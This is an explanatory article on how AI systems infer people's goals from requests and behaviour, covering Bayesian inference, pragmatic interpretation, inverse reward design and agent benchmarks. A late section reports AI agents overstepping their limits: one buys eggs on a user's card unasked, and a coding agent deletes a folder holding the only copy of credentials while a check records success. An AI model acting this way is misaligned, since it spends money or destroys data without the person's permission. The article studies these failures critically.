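# Stated and inferred goals: how AI systems work out what a person wants from words and behaviour

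## What it means to state a goal and to reveal one

An AI system that acts for a person has to find out what that person wants. The person can say so, in an instruction or a passing remark, or the system can infer it from what they do, such as what they bought last time, which draft they deleted or where they pushed a robot's arm. For a long time, separate groups of researchers studied these two sources. Lin, Fried and colleagues point out in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) that most work on learning people's preferences from their actions came from robotics and reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and that most of it did not use language. An assistant that takes requests in plain language and also has its user's history needs both sources.

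Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent can see her last dozen trips. She didn't accept a long layover on any of them, although cheaper tickets with longer waits were on sale. Friday's cheapest fare has a seven-hour stop in Frankfurt.

The agent learns from her words that price matters to her on this trip, but nothing about layovers, which she didn't mention. It learns from her bookings that she has chosen more expensive flights with shorter waits, but not why or whether she would do so again. Her employer may have paid for those tickets while she is paying for this one, or she may have meant "cheapest of the flights I would actually take" when she said "cheapest".

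When nothing a person said or did settles what an agent should buy for them, the choice depends on the model. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 New York hotels. The average nightly price of the hotels they chose ranged from $247 to $393, depending on the model. The more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, and followed them where the request left the choice open. Weaker models either kept picking the same position in the list, whichever hotel was there, or showed almost no preference among the hotels.

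### Goals and estimates of goals

A goal is the outcome a person is trying to bring about, including any conditions on how the system gets there. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, write this as a pair, $g = (o, R)$: an outcome $o$ and a set $R$ of requirements, each small enough to check separately. The traveller's outcome is a ticket to Lisbon. Her requirements include travelling on Friday and paying as little as possible, and may or may not include a short layover. (Kim and colleagues count only goals that come up explicitly in a conversation. The layover condition can be part of her goal without ever coming up.)

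A person states a goal by putting it into words for the system, which is called the explicit channel. The system infers a goal from behaviour that the person did not mean as an instruction, which is called the implicit channel. A stated or inferred goal can differ from the person's actual goal, so a careful system keeps a goal estimate, meaning its current probabilities for the goals the person might have.

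Bayes' rule gives the standard way to update that estimate. If $x$ is something the system observes, a sentence or an action, then

$$P(g \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(x \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The probability of a goal after an observation is how probable the goal seemed beforehand, multiplied by how probable the observation would be if the person had that goal, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to one. The probability of the observation given the goal, $P(x \mid g)$, is called the likelihood. The name misleads people because the likelihood is not the probability of the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the name an unfortunate choice that statisticians can no longer undo.

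The rule is often impossible to compute. *MindZero* (2026), which applies it to a user whom an assistant watches over time, notes that there are endless possible goals and that finding each likelihood requires planning out what a person with that goal would have done. *MindZero* therefore trains a model to produce plausible goals and their probabilities directly.

### How probable is an action, given a goal?

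To get a likelihood for an action, the system needs a model of how people choose. If people always took the best option, one odd booking would rule a goal out for good. The usual model is softer. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_g(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_g(c'))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $r_g(c)$ is how good option $c$ is for someone with goal $g$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random; as $\beta$ grows, the best option wins nearly every time. (Some papers divide by a parameter $\lambda$ instead, which is $1/\beta$, so there a large value means a noisier person.)

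Suppose the traveller once paid $240 for a nonstop flight when a $180 ticket had a seven-hour stop. Let $60 be one unit of reward. If the traveller cares only about price, the cheap ticket is better by one unit. If the traveller also minds a long wait as much as paying $120 more, the nonstop is better by one unit. With $\beta = 1$, a traveller with the first goal buys the nonstop 27% of the time, and one with the second buys it 73% of the time. If the two goals start out equally likely, this booking raises the probability of the second to 73%. Three such bookings raise it to 95%, if they are independent given the goal. With $\beta = 3$, one booking is enough for 95%.

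So $\beta$ determines how much a single act counts, and designers usually have to assume its value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one value of $\beta$ for all human feedback, and proposes varying it according to how reliable each piece is likely to be.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this formula from a short list of axioms. The central one, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, is that a person's relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis notes that this fails when options resemble each other. If a traveller likes a nonstop and a one-stop flight equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If the same one-stop ticket is then listed on two websites, the formula gives each listing a third, and the nonstop drops to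 a third as well, though the traveller's preferences haven't changed. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent *should* choose, so the derivation isn't evidence that travellers actually choose this way.

### Speech is not always explicit, and action is not always implicit

In the flight case, words convey a goal explicitly and actions convey one implicitly, but many other cases don't follow this pattern.

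People sometimes act in order to be understood. In *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 59 people move through a grid with three possible goal squares. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right square. Others earned one based on how well a partner, who would see only their moves, did at the same task. The second group more often took the path that ruled out the other squares, in an average of 1.82 of three trials per goal, against 1.05 for the first group. In another experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and some cost points. People who were showing detoured to cross several safe colours and looped back and forth where those colours met, which would not help someone who only wanted to get across. The same path therefore has a different likelihood depending on whether the person is performing the task or teaching it. An agent that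 treats twelve ordinary bookings as deliberate demonstrations will infer too much from them.

The wording of a request can also reveal preferences that the request doesn't state. Lin and colleagues use the example "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which as an instruction picks out one ticket. If that ticket is also the expensive one, an agent that looked only at the choice might conclude that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the user could have called it "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that they chose it for the airline and leaves open what they prefer on price.

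Other remarks hardly look like requests. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test environment with simulated travellers, a traveller hints at wanting direct flights by mentioning a packed schedule. In *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2025) give the example of saying "I'm cold" to ask someone to close the window, and they object to the habit in robotics of classing gaze as implicit and speech as explicit. They had 36 people do assembly, sorting and polishing with a robot that either responded to indirect requests or took only direct commands. People who could speak indirectly rated the teamwork as smoother and the robot as better aligned with their goals. Two experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, so this is evidence about what people like in a partner, not about what a machine can understand.

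*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of such cases and classifies 198 published systems along six facets. One facet, explicitness, is whether the expression itself shows what would satisfy the person, regardless of the medium. Spoken requests, sliders and pointing at an object all count as explicit. An example image or a half-finished sketch does not, because the system has to guess which of its features matter. Logs of ordinary computer use are the least explicit. A system called GUMBO infers a person's routines from such logs, although the person never addressed it.

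That line runs close to the one between stated and inferred goals but doesn't coincide with it. Two questions are in play, and some of the examples come out differently on each:

| What the person does | Meant for the system? | Can the system read the goal off it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the cheapest flight | Yes | Mostly |
| Sets a maximum price on a slider | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrates a task or supplies a sample image | Yes | No |
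| Remarks that their schedule is packed | Yes | No |
| Books a nonstop for the twelfth time | No | No |

Ram and colleagues studied systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so their counts are weak evidence about booking agents, though their vocabulary applies well enough. Almost none of the systems distinguished a wish, which the user might trade against other things, from a settled intention. This is a problem for the traveller, whose "cheapest" could be either.

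The word "implicit" can mislead here. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a much-used framework for learning from many kinds of human behaviour, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) call a choice implicit when nobody laid out the options. If a robot shows a person two routes and asks which is better, the options are explicit. If the person switches the robot off, the robot has to work out that the options were "off" and "leave it running". By this usage even a plain spoken instruction is an implicit choice, since the speaker picked it from all the sentences they might have said. The difference between stating a goal and revealing one is closer to another contrast that Jeon and colleagues draw, between information people communicate on purpose and information they leak. They warn that a system can get an implicit set of options wrong and so infer less accurately what the person wants. The booking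 agent runs the same risk if it assumes the traveller saw a cheap fare that her screen never displayed.

### Why the goal itself is hard to pin down

Often a person has no definite goal for an agent to discover, although the discussion so far has assumed that the traveller has one. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe human goals as layered, partly hidden even from the person who has them, and liable to change.

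The layers matter because the same request can serve different purposes. Seven hours in Frankfurt may be acceptable if the traveller wants to stretch a small travel budget, but it defeats the purpose if she wants to arrive rested for her sister's wedding. Asking "why?" moves up a layer and asking "how?" moves down one, and a request usually comes from somewhere in the middle.

People leave much of what they want unsaid because they expect others to fill it in. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment and may still need emergency contacts to get through. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), a study of instructions to robots, found that people leave out more steps as tasks get bigger, using one higher-level phrase for several movements, and that robots handle the missing steps poorly.

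People can leave out important goals even when asked to list them all. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of 28. Among the 62 who completed the task properly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. The long list probably encouraged ticking, but the students also ranked the objectives they ticked, and 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, while one in ten had missed the most important one.

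Sometimes a request leaves out a detail because the user has not decided it yet. Ram and colleagues separate three reasons for such gaps. The user may not care (any seat will do), may have a preference but not have stated it (as with the layover, perhaps), or may form a preference only after seeing the options. The last case is common when people work with chatbots. Kim and colleagues traced the requirements in 638 logged conversations, many of them with GPT-4-era models, using a language model to label them with over 90% accuracy on manual checks. Users did most of the goal-setting overall, but in writing, data analysis and planning, the model introduced between 33% and 47% of the specific requirements. In those conversations the goal formed partly during the exchange, so a system could not have found all of it in the user's first message.

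Behaviour is also an incomplete guide to a person's goal because it is a record of the past, as Molinaro and colleagues observe, while a goal is about what the person wants next. A system can correctly explain all of the traveller's old bookings and still be wrong about what the traveller wants on Friday.

Molinaro and colleagues propose storing goals as a lasting representation that people and AI systems share, instead of leaving them scattered over chats and documents. Each goal would link upward to its purpose and downward to its steps, and would be marked to show whether the person endorsed it or the system merely inferred it. The system would make suggestions for the person to correct. The design is untested, and they concede that even an accurate record doesn't guarantee that the system will act on it. For the booking agent, the mark seems the most useful part, because it would show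 that the agent inferred "avoids long layovers" and the traveller has never confirmed it.

The agent first interprets the traveller's request, then her past bookings, and judges how far to trust each as evidence. It combines them into one estimate of what she wants, and asks her if that estimate is too uncertain to justify buying a ticket. It then has to update the estimate when she changes her mind, whether or not she says so. If her words and habits still suggest different flights, it has to decide which to follow.

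## Interpreting what a person says they want

The booking agent starts with one request, for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. Suppose the traveller wants either the cheapest ticket with any layover (goal A) or the cheapest ticket with a short layover (goal B). Before she speaks, the agent gives each goal a probability of one half.

The agent can take her words literally, or it can interpret them pragmatically, considering the situation and what else she could have said. It can also treat the request as an imperfect statement of her goal, made with only some flights in mind. Each approach uses a different likelihood in Bayes' rule and can lead the agent to choose a different ticket.

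### Taking the words literally

A literal listener rules out the goals that the words don't fit and leaves the others in the same proportions as before:

$$P_{\text{lit}}(g \mid u) \propto T(u, g)\,P(g)$$

Here $u$ is the utterance, and $T(u,g)$ is 1 if the words fit goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. "Cheapest" fits both A and B, so the literal listener stays at 50:50. If the traveller had said "cheapest, any layover", only A would have fit.

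People also call a machine literal in a cruder sense, when it treats the words as the whole goal and gives no value to anything the person didn't mention. Such an agent is certain of goal A because the request mentions only price, so it buys the ticket with a seven-hour layover in Frankfurt. The literal listener, by contrast, has learned nothing about layovers and still considers both goals possible.

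The cruder version, treating a request as a complete statement of what the person wants, works when they have written down everything that matters, such as the part number in an order for a spare part. The literal listener is a reasonable default in many more cases, especially when the agent has no good model of how the person talks.

### What else could she have said?

People usually hear more in a sentence than its literal content. If a colleague reports that some of the invoices are paid, most listeners conclude that some are not, because a colleague who had paid them all would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions by assuming that speakers try to be truthful, informative and brief. The rational speech act model turns that idea into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*,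 build it on top of the literal listener. They add a speaker who picks words with that listener in mind:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid g) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\text{lit}}(g \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

and a pragmatic listener who reasons backwards from the words to the goal:

$$P_{\text{prag}}(g \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid g)\,P(g)$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of an utterance, such as its length. A larger $\alpha$ means the speaker more reliably picks the most useful phrase, just as a larger $\beta$ meant more reliable choices among purchases. With $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, the probability that the speaker chooses a phrase is proportional to the literal listener's belief in the right goal after hearing it.

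Let the traveller have two phrases to choose from, "cheapest" and "cheapest, any layover". If her goal is A, both are true. The short one would leave a literal listener half convinced of A and the long one would convince it completely, so she uses them in the ratio 1 to 2 and says "cheapest" a third of the time. If her goal is B, only "cheapest" is true and she always says it. The pragmatic listener therefore gets

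$$P(B \mid \text{“cheapest”}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

She said nothing about layovers, and the agent is now 75% confident that she wants a short one. The result is fragile, though. Here is what happens to it under other assumptions:

| What the agent assumes | Probability of B after "cheapest" |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how she chooses words | 50% |
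| She could also have said "cheapest, any layover" | 75% |
| The same, with a more careful speaker ($\alpha = 3$) | 90% |
| The same as 75%, but the extra words make the long phrase half as attractive | 67% |
| The same as 75%, but A was three times as likely as B beforehand | 44% |
| She could also have said "cheapest, short layover", at equal cost | 50% |
| "Cheapest, short layover" was the only other phrase | 25% |

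If goal B has its own phrase that is just as easy to say, a traveller with that goal also says "cheapest" only a third of the time, and the agent can no longer draw the inference. If B is the only goal with its own phrase, the inference reverses. Her silence about layovers can be evidence that she wants a short one, evidence that she doesn't, or no evidence either way, depending on what the agent believes she could have said instead.

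The 75% figure comes mostly from leaving out one of the two phrases, since English has both. An agent needs a specific reason to think that the traveller could have used one phrase but not the other. A booking form can provide one. If she left a box for "short layovers only" unticked, the agent has some evidence for goal A, but if she never noticed the box, the agent has none. Jeon and colleagues describe the same danger for any set of options that the system has to guess. Pragmatic interpretation therefore works best with menus, forms and settled jargon, where both sides know the alternatives.

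A request also isn't true or false in the way that a report about invoices is. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) therefore replaces literal truth in the speaker's formula with a rule about whether someone in that situation could properly say the words. The flight calculation does the same thing informally, using whether a phrase "fits" a goal.

### A request as imperfect evidence

A person's instructions may suit the situations they have in mind and still leave out something that matters in another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. The formula rewards reaching the target and scores dirt above grass, but it leaves out lava because the engineer expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt. A robot that treats the formula as the definition of its goal will drive through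 lava if that is the shorter route.

Inverse reward design treats the written formula as an observation about the true one. It assumes that engineers tend to write formulas that produce good behaviour *in the environment they were thinking of*:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde M$ is the environment the engineer had in mind. The expectation is the average true reward of the robot's behaviour $\xi$ when it follows the written reward in that environment. Bayes' rule gives probabilities for the true reward. If the environment has no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to identical behaviour, so the robot can't infer which one the engineer wanted.

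The exact calculation is hard because it requires working out what the robot would have done under every reward formula the engineer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out how it would behave in the original environment under the formula the engineer did write, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. A larger $\beta$ represents more trust in the engineer.

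The same reasoning applies to the flight. Suppose the traveller usually flies routes where every stop is short, and had those in mind when she asked for the cheapest ticket. On those routes, a person with goal A would buy the same ticket as a person with goal B, so either could reasonably ask for the "cheapest". The agent therefore can't infer from her request whether she would accept seven hours in Frankfurt, and the probabilities stay at 50:50. The pragmatic reading could have moved them to 75:25 by assuming that she considered mentioning layovers and decided against it. Here the agent assumes that she didn't think about layovers.

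An agent that is unsure what a person wants still has to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot choose the plan that did best under the worst of the rewards it considered likely. In grid worlds, this robot drove into lava less often than one that optimised the reward as written, even without a lava detector. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, because it headed for a target that both recognised. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort the terrain into known categories, because it sometimes classified lava as something safe. The engineers were simulated too, so these results don't show what real people leave out of a reward, or how often.

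Planning for the worst has two drawbacks. The robot avoids everything unforeseen, even a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Its choice can also depend on the point of comparison. Take the two tickets from the previous section, $180 with the long stop and $240 nonstop. Under goal A the cheap ticket is better by $60. Suppose that under goal B the nonstop is better by $60, once the wait is given a dollar value. Compared with the nonstop, the cheap ticket might turn out $60 worse, so a cautious agent buys the nonstop. If the cheap ticket is the point of comparison instead, the same reasoning leads the agent to buy the cheap one. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best point of comparison was the robot's average behaviour in the original environment, which for the traveller would mean the kind of trip she had in mind.

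This approach suits standing instructions and rules that someone wrote before circumstances changed. It is less useful when the traveller is looking at Friday's flights as she types.

### Instructions and descriptions

A traveller can tell an AI agent what to do now ("book the 9:40 via Madrid"), or tell it what she values ("I can't stand long layovers") and leave the choice to the agent. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call the first an instruction and the second a description, and work out when a helpful speaker should prefer each.

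Their setting is mushroom picking. Each patch offers three mushrooms, and each colour and texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. The speaker knows the values, sees the current patch and may send one message. The listener then picks from $H$ patches, of which the speaker has seen only one. $H$ is the horizon, and it measures how long the listener will have to manage alone. The speaker's utility is

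$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

With a horizon of $H = 1$, the best message is an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one". In a patch with no spotted red mushroom, that instruction is useless, and a literal listener picks at random. A description such as "blue ones are bad" may help a little less now, but it applies in every patch. In one simulated example, a speaker with a long enough horizon described green mushrooms although the current patch had none, because that information would be the most useful later.

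Sumers and colleagues then tested this by having 99 participants advise imaginary tourists, picking a total of 2,772 messages from drop-down menus. Each tourist would visit one visible mushroom patch and zero, one or three unseen ones. Participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for the others, much as the model predicts. The model also predicts that a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward will sometimes exaggerate how good spotted mushrooms are, but participants regularly chose the true statement even when the exaggeration would have worked better.

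A listener can learn from the kind of sentence it hears. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present choice, while a description suggests that they were thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the speaker's horizon (how far ahead they were thinking) and the values together. Using the participants' messages, it earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, against 0.79 for a literal listener and 0.83 and 0.91 for listeners with a fixed horizon. It also did very slightly better than a listener that was given the true horizon (0.93), presumably because people don't follow the theory exactly. Most of the gain over the literal listener came from instructions, where the words leave more to infer.

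Many real sentences both identify an option and express a lasting preference. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be telling two cheap flights apart. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, people wrote 2,568 messages, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64" to "anything but american". The first identifies a ticket but reveals little about what the person will want on the next trip, while the second should hold for a long time. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of reading the messages by how often each picked the person's best flight from a new set of three. Treating every message as identifying a ticket gave 52.8%, treating every message as a statement of preference gave 57.8%, and a half-and-half mixture gave 59.1%. A program that knew which reading would work better for each message would have reached 62.9%.

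People may give instructions less often than the amount of research on them suggests, at least when teaching. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other through free-form messages. Evaluations such as praise appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and commands in 6%. Spelling out the best route in that game was harder than saying what was good about it, so people would probably use commands more often for simple jobs.

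### When a pragmatic reading does worse

A pragmatic listener relies on a model of the speaker, and the model may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake costs more: treating someone who is just pursuing a goal as if they were teaching it, or the reverse. They prove that the first is never the better mistake to make. Let $H_0$ be a person who simply pursues the goal and $H_1$ one who adapts their behaviour to teach a literal robot. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the robots that respond best to each. If both sides want the same outcome, its value $U$ obeys

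$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle step holds because a person who adapts to the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. The proof applies equally to words and actions.

Suppose the traveller in the flight case says "cheapest" out of habit, whatever her goal is. The right answer is then 50:50, but a pragmatic agent assigns 75% to goal B and may stop looking for further evidence. If she does choose her words as the model assumes, a literal agent stays at 50:50 when it could have reached 75%, but its estimate still reflects its uncertainty about her goal.

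The pragmatic robot did worse with real people than in the theorem. Milli and Dragan used Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, in which some people were only crossing the grid and others were also teaching. Even with the people who were trying to teach, a robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant. This is partly because people vary, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. A more accurate model of the person didn't solve the problem, and Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still give worse inferences about goals.

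That seems to conflict with the mushroom experiment, where pragmatic listeners clearly beat the literal one. A likely explanation is that the mushroom participants chose from menus, so the listener knew exactly what else they could have said, while a person crossing a grid has a huge number of possible paths and no agreed code. If that's right, an agent that works with free text is somewhere in between and should treat its pragmatic conclusions as tentative.

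### What language-model agents miss

Current agents run on language models, which don't normally calculate any of these formulas. Their ways of interpreting what people say come from text and training, and researchers have to test how well they work.

*Implicit Intelligence*, a benchmark that the data company Labelbox published in February 2026, tests whether agents meet requirements that the user never mentions. It has 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, in four categories:

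- *Implicit reasoning* (70 scenarios), where the context changes what a good response is, as with the phone silenced for a medical appointment.
- *Catastrophic risk* (56), such as a request to delete old documents when some belong to active projects or have no backup.
- *Privacy and security* (46), such as forwarding an email thread to a new vendor when the thread contains internal remarks about pricing.
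- *Accessibility* (33), such as setting up video calls for a user with poor eyesight, who will also need larger text and higher contrast.

The agent sees the request and the list of actions it can take, but it has to look up the state of the phone, for example by checking the calendar or a file's backup status. A second language model simulates the phone according to fixed rules, and a third checks the result against a list of concrete conditions. The agent passes only if the result meets every condition. It can't ask the user anything, so the test doesn't measure whether it can notice an unstated subgoal and ask about it.

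The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5% and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3.1, 27.3%. The smallest model passed 4.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on catastrophic risk (50.0%) and GPT-5.2-pro on privacy (47.8%). Newer models didn't always score higher; GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. Letting models reason for longer changed the pass rate by between −3.4 and +1.5 points.

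These numbers overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Each scenario was revised until a leading model failed it, and the benchmark includes only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Strict scoring also raises the failure rates; GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual conditions on average. All 16 models date from 2025, so the scores are better evidence of where agents go wrong than of how often current agents do.

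Many of the failures came from not checking the state of the devices. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the phone, although a single query would have shown that the sound was going to an Apple TV with its own caption settings. In another, two people want to share a pair of earbuds, one each. Of 11 models, 89% switched on mono audio so that each earbud carried the full sound, but only 11% also corrected a balance setting that made one earbud much louder. The agents that passed tended to check the current state before acting and the effect afterwards.

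Two newer tests also suggest that models are weak at checking. *TraceDance* (September 2026) builds test cases from records of agents at work. Nine frontier models passed 67.9% of the cases that required a valid command to a tool, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before going on. These cases too come from known bad behaviour, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the figures themselves. *AURA* (2026) scored how far answers to 100 queries met the user's unstated need. An older, small model scored 0.22 when it answered from the scene alone and 0.73 when it could look things up. Having it first work out the user's intent and use that to guide the search raised the score only to 0.80.

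### Reading too literally and reading in too much

An agent reads too literally when it misses a requirement that the person took for granted. In the best-known example, someone on the social network Mastodon wanted to wash their car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that four well-known assistants all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

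*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined the mistake in seven models by varying the question. Six preferred walking in every phrasing of the car-wash problem. Stating a longer distance moved them towards driving, just as it did when the errand was to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car should have decided the answer, but it only made driving somewhat more likely at every distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that models focus on the stated distance and overlook the unstated requirement. The error also depends on the instructions a model is given. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when its instructions contained only a framework for structured reasoning. When the same framework was inside a long set of product instructions, it was right between 0% and 30% of the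 time.

An agent over-interprets a request when it acts on a goal or permission that the person never gave. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen on the journalist's card for about $31, including delivery. The request was some evidence that the journalist wanted eggs, but not enough to justify spending money.

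A test that checks only the stated task can miss both kinds of error, reading a request too literally and reading too much into it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, a programming agent, received a casually worded request to clean up a folder containing rubbish, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords and keys. The agent deleted everything, and the automatic check reported success because the rubbish was gone. An overliteral agent usually leaves something undone or unsuitable, so a tester has to look for what is missing. To find the extra changes made by an agent that reads too much into a request, the tester has to compare everything before and after the task.

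The two errors are also hard to separate in the case of the deleted folder. The agent read "clean up" as broadly as the words allow, and so assumed a permission that nobody had given. *Implicit Intelligence* describes much the same mistake, deleting every old document, as reading the request too literally.

Agents seem to treat the lack of a stated limit as permission more often than they should. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks. Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but took them 17.1% of the time when the testers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was matching a sentence about limits rather than working out the limits from the task. Inferring permission from a missing limit is like inferring a layover preference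 from a missing phrase. The inference is sound only if the person would have mentioned any limit they wanted, and someone who never imagined that a clean-up could destroy their passwords would not have thought to forbid it.

Users who report problems with AI agents complain far more often about overreach than about needless questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 cases of agents going beyond the intended scope of a task, 7.5% of its total, and 276 of agents taking a serious step without permission, but only 81 of agents asking when they should have carried on. People probably remember a deleted file better than a needless question, so the true ratio may be less lopsided.

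How much an agent may read into a request also depends on what it is about to do. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) give more latitude after a vague request ("fix the build") than after a precise one. They also excuse an extra step if the agent can reverse it and has clearly reported it, but penalize the agent for not reporting it. Under those rules, the booking agent could put a nonstop flight on hold, tell the traveller that it costs $60 more and explain why it chose that flight. The exception for reversible steps would not cover buying her a non-refundable ticket based on a 75% guess, whichever flight it chose.

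## Inferring a goal from what a person does

A kitchen robot is watching a cook who hasn't told it whether she is making a salad or a stew, and it gives each a probability of one half. She chops a carrot, then reaches for a large bowl instead of the pot next to it. The robot can treat both movements as evidence by judging how much sense each would make if she wanted a salad and if she wanted a stew. This method is called inverse planning because it reasons from actions to a goal, the reverse of ordinary planning.

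### From a movement to a probability

The robot first lists the goals the cook might have. For each goal, it works out how good every available action is, counting both the immediate result and the best way to continue afterwards. It turns those values into likelihoods with the Boltzmann formula and updates its goal estimate by Bayes' rule.

A chopped carrot is as useful in a salad as in a stew. Both goals give the action the same likelihood, so the estimate stays at 50:50. Now suppose that reaching for the bowl is one unit better than reaching for the pot if the cook is making salad, and one unit worse if she is making stew. With $\beta = 2$,

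$$P(\text{bowl} \mid \text{salad}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 1} = 0.88, \qquad P(\text{bowl} \mid \text{stew}) = \frac{1}{e^{2} + 1} = 0.12$$

and the probability of salad rises to

$$P(\text{salad} \mid \text{bowl}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the likelihoods are 0.62 and 0.38, and the estimate rises only to 0.62. In this example, each reach for the bowl multiplies the odds of salad by $e^\beta$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta = 2$ and 1.6 when $\beta = 0.5$.

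Planning for every goal on the list takes the most computation. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, reduced this computation by making the value of a position depend only on its distance from the goal. People clicked on tasks on a screen, and a virtual robot shared the work. One version of the robot predicted the person's next task while their avatar was still moving. Another waited until the avatar arrived, and a third kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. Teams with the predictive robot finished sooner and people preferred it, even though some of its predictions were wrong. A program drew the avatar's path after each click, so the experiment shows that early predictions are useful, but it doesn't show that goals are as easy to infer from real human movement.

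For richer tasks, a general planning program can help infer the goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, from October 2026, still follows the same steps. Its method measures how efficiently the observed actions serve each goal and can convert that measure to a likelihood with a Boltzmann formula.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Suppose the cook puts the bowl back and takes the pot. In the calculation above, the second reach cancels the first, and the robot's estimate returns to 50:50. But most onlookers would guess stew, because they would assume that she took the bowl without thinking and then noticed her mistake.

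The Boltzmann formula has no room for that story. It describes someone who knows how good every option is and sometimes picks a worse one anyway. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the errors in the planning instead. Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, assumes that a person behaves as follows:

1. The person searches for a plan but considers only a limited number of possible situations. The model draws this limit at random, and very long searches are rare.
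2. The search is noisy. The person usually explores the most promising situation next, but not always. The probability of exploring situation $s$ is proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$, where $f$ is the cost so far plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to goal $g$, and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise.
3. When the search reaches its limit, the person carries out the partial plan it has produced.
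4. The person plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

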